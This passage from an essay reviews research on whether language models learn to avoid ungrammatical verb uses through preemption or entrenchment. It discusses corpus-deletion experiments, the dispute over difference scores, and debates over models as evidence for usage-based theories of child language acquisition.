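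Leong and Linzen (2026) looked instead at evidence against a form, in their case the passive. English speakers can say "the meeting lasted an hour" but not "an hour was lasted by the meeting". Wang, Shi and Misra (2026), in *Disentangling Statistical Preemption from Entrenchment in Language Models' Avoidance of Overgeneralization*, separated two kinds of evidence that Leong and Linzen had treated together. Both are indirect negative evidence, meaning sentences people do use, from which a learner could infer that some other sentence is unacceptable.

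According to the first account, preemption, learners notice when speakers use one form where another could have been used. If people keep saying "she made him laugh" when "she laughed him" would mean the same thing, learners conclude that the second form is not available. According to the second account, entrenchment, every ordinary use of the verb counts, so "he laughed" and "she laughed at me" would also make "she laughed him" less acceptable. For "donate", preemption relies on sentences like "donated the books to the library", and entrenchment adds sentences like "she donated blood".

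Researchers have trouble telling these accounts apart in studies of people, because verbs that are common in the competing form tend to be common overall. *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* notes that Ben Ambridge and colleagues found entrenchment without preemption in 2015, then reported in 2018 that both effects were reliable but rarely separable. Experiments with invented languages give researchers more control over what learners hear. Anna Samara and colleagues (2025) ran five such experiments. All five supported preemption, and three showed no effect of entrenchment.

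### Removing "made her laugh"

With a language model, researchers can control everything the learner reads. Wang and colleagues trained their models on the English part of CHILDES, a collection of transcribed conversations between children and caregivers. The English part has about 26 million words, or a little over two years of input at Misra and Kim's suggested upper limit. The models were about the size of those in the dative study. Wang and colleagues chose six verbs that English speakers normally use without an object: "go", "laugh", "cry", "sleep", "sneeze" and "smile".

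For each verb, they made two versions of the corpus. One lacked every sentence of the "made her laugh" type with that verb. The other kept those sentences but lacked an equal number of the verb's other uses, such as "he laughed". The verb was therefore equally frequent in both versions, and only the kind of evidence differed. They trained five models on each version and measured the probability of 100 new sentences per verb, such as "Tommy laugh Mary". (They had reduced all words to their base forms, so that "laugh" and "laughed" counted as the same word.)

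Before this, they checked that models trained on the full corpus showed the pattern they wanted to explain. These models assigned a lower probability to "Tommy laugh Mary" than to "Tommy make Mary laugh". For verbs like "hit", which take an object, the models assigned a higher probability to the version without "make".

If the models learned through preemption, removing the "made her laugh" sentences should make "laughed her" more likely. For most of the six verbs, it became less likely. (One sentence in the results section says the opposite, but the summary and the plotted results both show a decrease.) Training on "made her laugh" apparently supported "laughed her" instead of blocking it. Wang and colleagues suggest that verbs like "boil" are responsible. English speakers say both "made the water boil" and "boiled the water", so a model can learn that the two constructions go together and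 extend the link to "laugh".

During training, they also measured the probability of both test forms before and after each batch of text that contained a sentence like "made her laugh". The two probabilities tended to rise and fall together, whereas preemption predicts that one should rise as the other falls. This is weaker evidence than the deletions, because the two test sentences share all their words except "make", so their probabilities might move together after any batch. Taking the same measurement on batches without the construction would be a useful comparison.

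Wang and colleagues then deleted the construction for all verbs at once, removing 7,452 sentences. This made "laughed her" and its equivalents more likely, as preemption predicts, although the effect was weak. One explanation they offer is that this deletion also removes the link that "boil" provides. Their follow-up fits that explanation poorly. They deleted the construction only for verbs that take no object, which left "made the water boil" in place, and most of the effect remained, though not for "laugh". They conclude that sentences with other verbs that take no object help to rule out "laughed her". If so, models do learn from competition between forms, but they learn across a whole class of verbs, whereas linguists usually assume that this learning happens verb by verb.

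The single-verb result needs some caution because the deletions were small. Wang and colleagues removed 99 sentences for "laugh", 31 for "sneeze" and only 15 for "smile", out of about five million utterances. When they repeated the experiment with ordinary word forms, the effects for "sneeze" and "smile" switched to the direction preemption predicts. They also note that datives may behave differently. In Misra and Kim's work, the strength of preemption depended on properties of the recipient and theme in the sentences given to the models.

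The experiment suggests that reading "donated the books to the library" might lead a model to assign a higher probability to "donated the library the books". Yao and colleagues cannot test this with their existing models, because they deleted both forms together. They would need to delete only the POs of a single verb and then measure the probability of its DO.

### The dispute over difference scores

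Dongxin Guo, Jikun Wu and Siu Ming Yiu reached the opposite conclusion in *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?*, published four months earlier. They tested 14 existing models on 120 combinations of verb and construction, including datives. Their score is the surprisal of the unusual form minus that of the usual one, where surprisal is the negative log probability of a sentence, measured here in bits per word. A high score means the model assigns the unusual form a much lower probability.

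In one experiment, Guo, Wu and Yiu compared 20 verbs that have a clear competing form with 20 that do not, matched for overall frequency. Entrenchment alone would give the two groups similar scores. In the seven-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2, the verbs with a competing form averaged 2.36 bits per word and the others averaged 0.91. The researchers take this difference as decisive support for preemption. They also trained GPT-2 further on selected sentences and found that its scores shifted as expected under preemption.

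Wang and colleagues object that such a score can rise without the unusual form becoming any less likely. Suppose "made her laugh" has a surprisal of 4 bits per word and "laughed her" has 7, for a score of 3. If further training on "made her laugh" lowers these surprisals to 2 and 6, the score rises to 4, which looks like stronger preemption even though "laughed her" has become more likely. In their own experiment, "go", "laugh" and "sneeze" appear to show preemption when measured with a difference score, even though training on the supposedly preempting sentences made the unusual form more likely.

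The objection also weakens the comparison between the two groups of verbs. Guo, Wu and Yiu counted a verb as having a competitor only if one form made up at least 60% of its relevant uses. Such a common form should be easy for a model to predict, which raises the score whether or not the model has learned to avoid the alternative. The extra training also came after GPT-2 had formed its preferences, so it can show that those preferences are adjustable but not how the model first acquired them.

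Difference scores are still useful for some purposes, such as comparison with the DAIS ratings, which are also relative. Guo, Wu and Yiu report a correlation of 0.79 between one model's scores and these ratings. This is therefore good evidence that the model shares people's relative preferences, though it does not show that preemption produced them.

The DO preference score is also a difference, but Yao and colleagues use it to measure which of two acceptable forms a model prefers, and a preference is by definition relative. Their main measure is how the score changes with length. If training on more POs raised the probability of every PO by the same amount, every score would fall equally and the length coefficient would stay the same.

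The objection does limit what the length effect can show about each form. A model may have a short-first preference because it assigns low probability to DOs with long recipients, high probability to POs with long recipients, or both. The score cannot distinguish these cases, so the results do not show that models learned to avoid sentences like "gave the boy who signed up for class it". Yao and colleagues could find out without any new training by comparing the probabilities of DOs across their corpora, and then doing the same for POs.

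### Proofs of concept and their critics

Mahowald, who co-wrote the dative study, discusses the broader purpose of such experiments in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2026). He and Futrell argue that language models are a proof of concept for gradient, usage-based theories, which hold that people learn grammar from patterns in the language they hear and that grammatical categories and preferences come in degrees.

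Almost everyone accepts that a learner needs some tendency to choose one grammar over another, because any set of sentences is compatible with many grammars. Researchers call this tendency an inductive bias. Linguists in the tradition of Noam Chomsky have usually explained it as an innate limit on the grammars a child can consider. Futrell and Mahowald point out that large neural networks have no such narrow limit. These networks can memorise their training data, yet they generalise well, apparently because training favours simple patterns. A strict limit is therefore not logically necessary for learning, although people might still have one.

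Futrell and Mahowald do not think that models replace linguistic theory. In their view, a concept like "subject" remains the best way to describe and predict what a speaker or a network does, even if nothing in the brain or the network neatly corresponds to it. Yao and colleagues, for example, could not have designed the dative study without the concepts of recipient and theme.

The study's results fit a usage-based theory well, since the length preference is a matter of degree and is learned from dative sentences as well as others. But they are weak evidence against innate grammar, because theories of innate grammar are mainly about which sentences a language allows, and English allows both dative constructions.

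Several of the 25 commentaries that the journal published with the article concern the amount of data, and Futrell and Mahowald concede that models generally need far more of it than children do. Bjarki Ármannsson and colleagues give an example from Icelandic, where children seem to master one kind of gender agreement after hearing at most 20 million words. Native speakers accepted 99% of the correct test sentences and 0.3% of the incorrect ones. The best of the language models tested, which were state of the art in 2024, reached only 57% accuracy, though it had probably been trained on far more Icelandic than children hear.

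Futrell and Mahowald reply that the approach can achieve more than present models have. They would find it very surprising if statistical learning worked for English but failed for other languages, and they want more work on other languages and on smaller corpora. They cite the dative study as an example of work on smaller corpora. It partly answers the objection, because its models learned the length preference from about seven years' worth of words. But children use datives long before age seven, and the study doesn't show how early in training the preference appears.

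The number of words may also be a poor measure of the information available to a learner. Andrew Lampinen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that variety matters as well as quantity, and mentions a standard web corpus in which one 61-word sentence appears over 60,000 times. Children also learn from tone of voice, gestures and what they can see. That could matter especially for animacy, since a child can see that a dog is alive, while a model has to infer it from text.

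Other critics object to the models' architecture. Johan Bolhuis and colleagues argue that models only analyse strings of words, whereas the human mind builds hierarchical structures. Futrell and Mahowald reply that a system trained on strings can learn more than strings, just as children learn from sounds but acquire more than patterns of sound. This is a good reply to the claim that models cannot represent structure, but it does not show that they use structure in any given case, including the dative.

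A harder problem, raised by Jeffrey Bowers and Jeff Mitchell, is that models often learn "impossible" languages, with rules unlike those of any human language, about as easily as real ones. They see this as evidence that models lack the biases that help children learn. Futrell and Mahowald stress that in a 2024 study they co-wrote, every impossible version of English was harder for models to learn than the real one. Bowers and Mitchell reply that several versions were only slightly harder, and that the hardest had randomly shuffled words and so no order to learn.

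Futrell and Mahowald also argue that a model can be informative even if it learns impossible languages, and they doubt that people would fail to learn them. In a 2003 experiment, German speakers learned an impossible version of Italian about as well as the real language. This argument defends the limited claim that a preference can be learned from certain input, but it is a weaker defence of the claim that children learn the preference in the same way, because a learner that adapts to almost any order may need evidence that children don't need. The dative models were adaptable in this sense, since their preference shifted when Yao and colleagues reordered the corpus by length.

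The objection most relevant to children is that models do not develop as children do. Jeffrey Lidz and Katherine Howitt note that infants learn how verbs combine with nearby phrases by 15 or 16 months, a few months before they can handle questions in which a phrase is far from its verb. Lidz and Howitt favour models that explain why the steps come in that order. Bastian Bunzeck and colleagues add that children learn language to do things with it. In a study of Finnish and Polish, children mastered the "I" forms of verbs before the "you" forms, although they heard "you" forms very often. A computational model followed the frequencies and learned the "you" forms first.

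Futrell and Mahowald largely accept these points and treat them as a research programme, which would include building models that learn through interaction and studying more closely the order in which models learn things. That is reasonable, but the evidence is still to come. For now, Ben Ambridge's more modest position is easier to defend. Ambridge, a child language researcher who would rather large language models did not exist, regards them as proof that a system can learn grammar without starting from abstract rules, which leaves open how children do it.

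The dative study supports the claim that models can learn a preference for short-first order from text alone. Children may have another source for this preference. Short phrases are probably easier to plan and say first, so a child might put them first without learning to do so from other speakers. We can't tell from a model trained only on text how much of the human preference comes from this ease.
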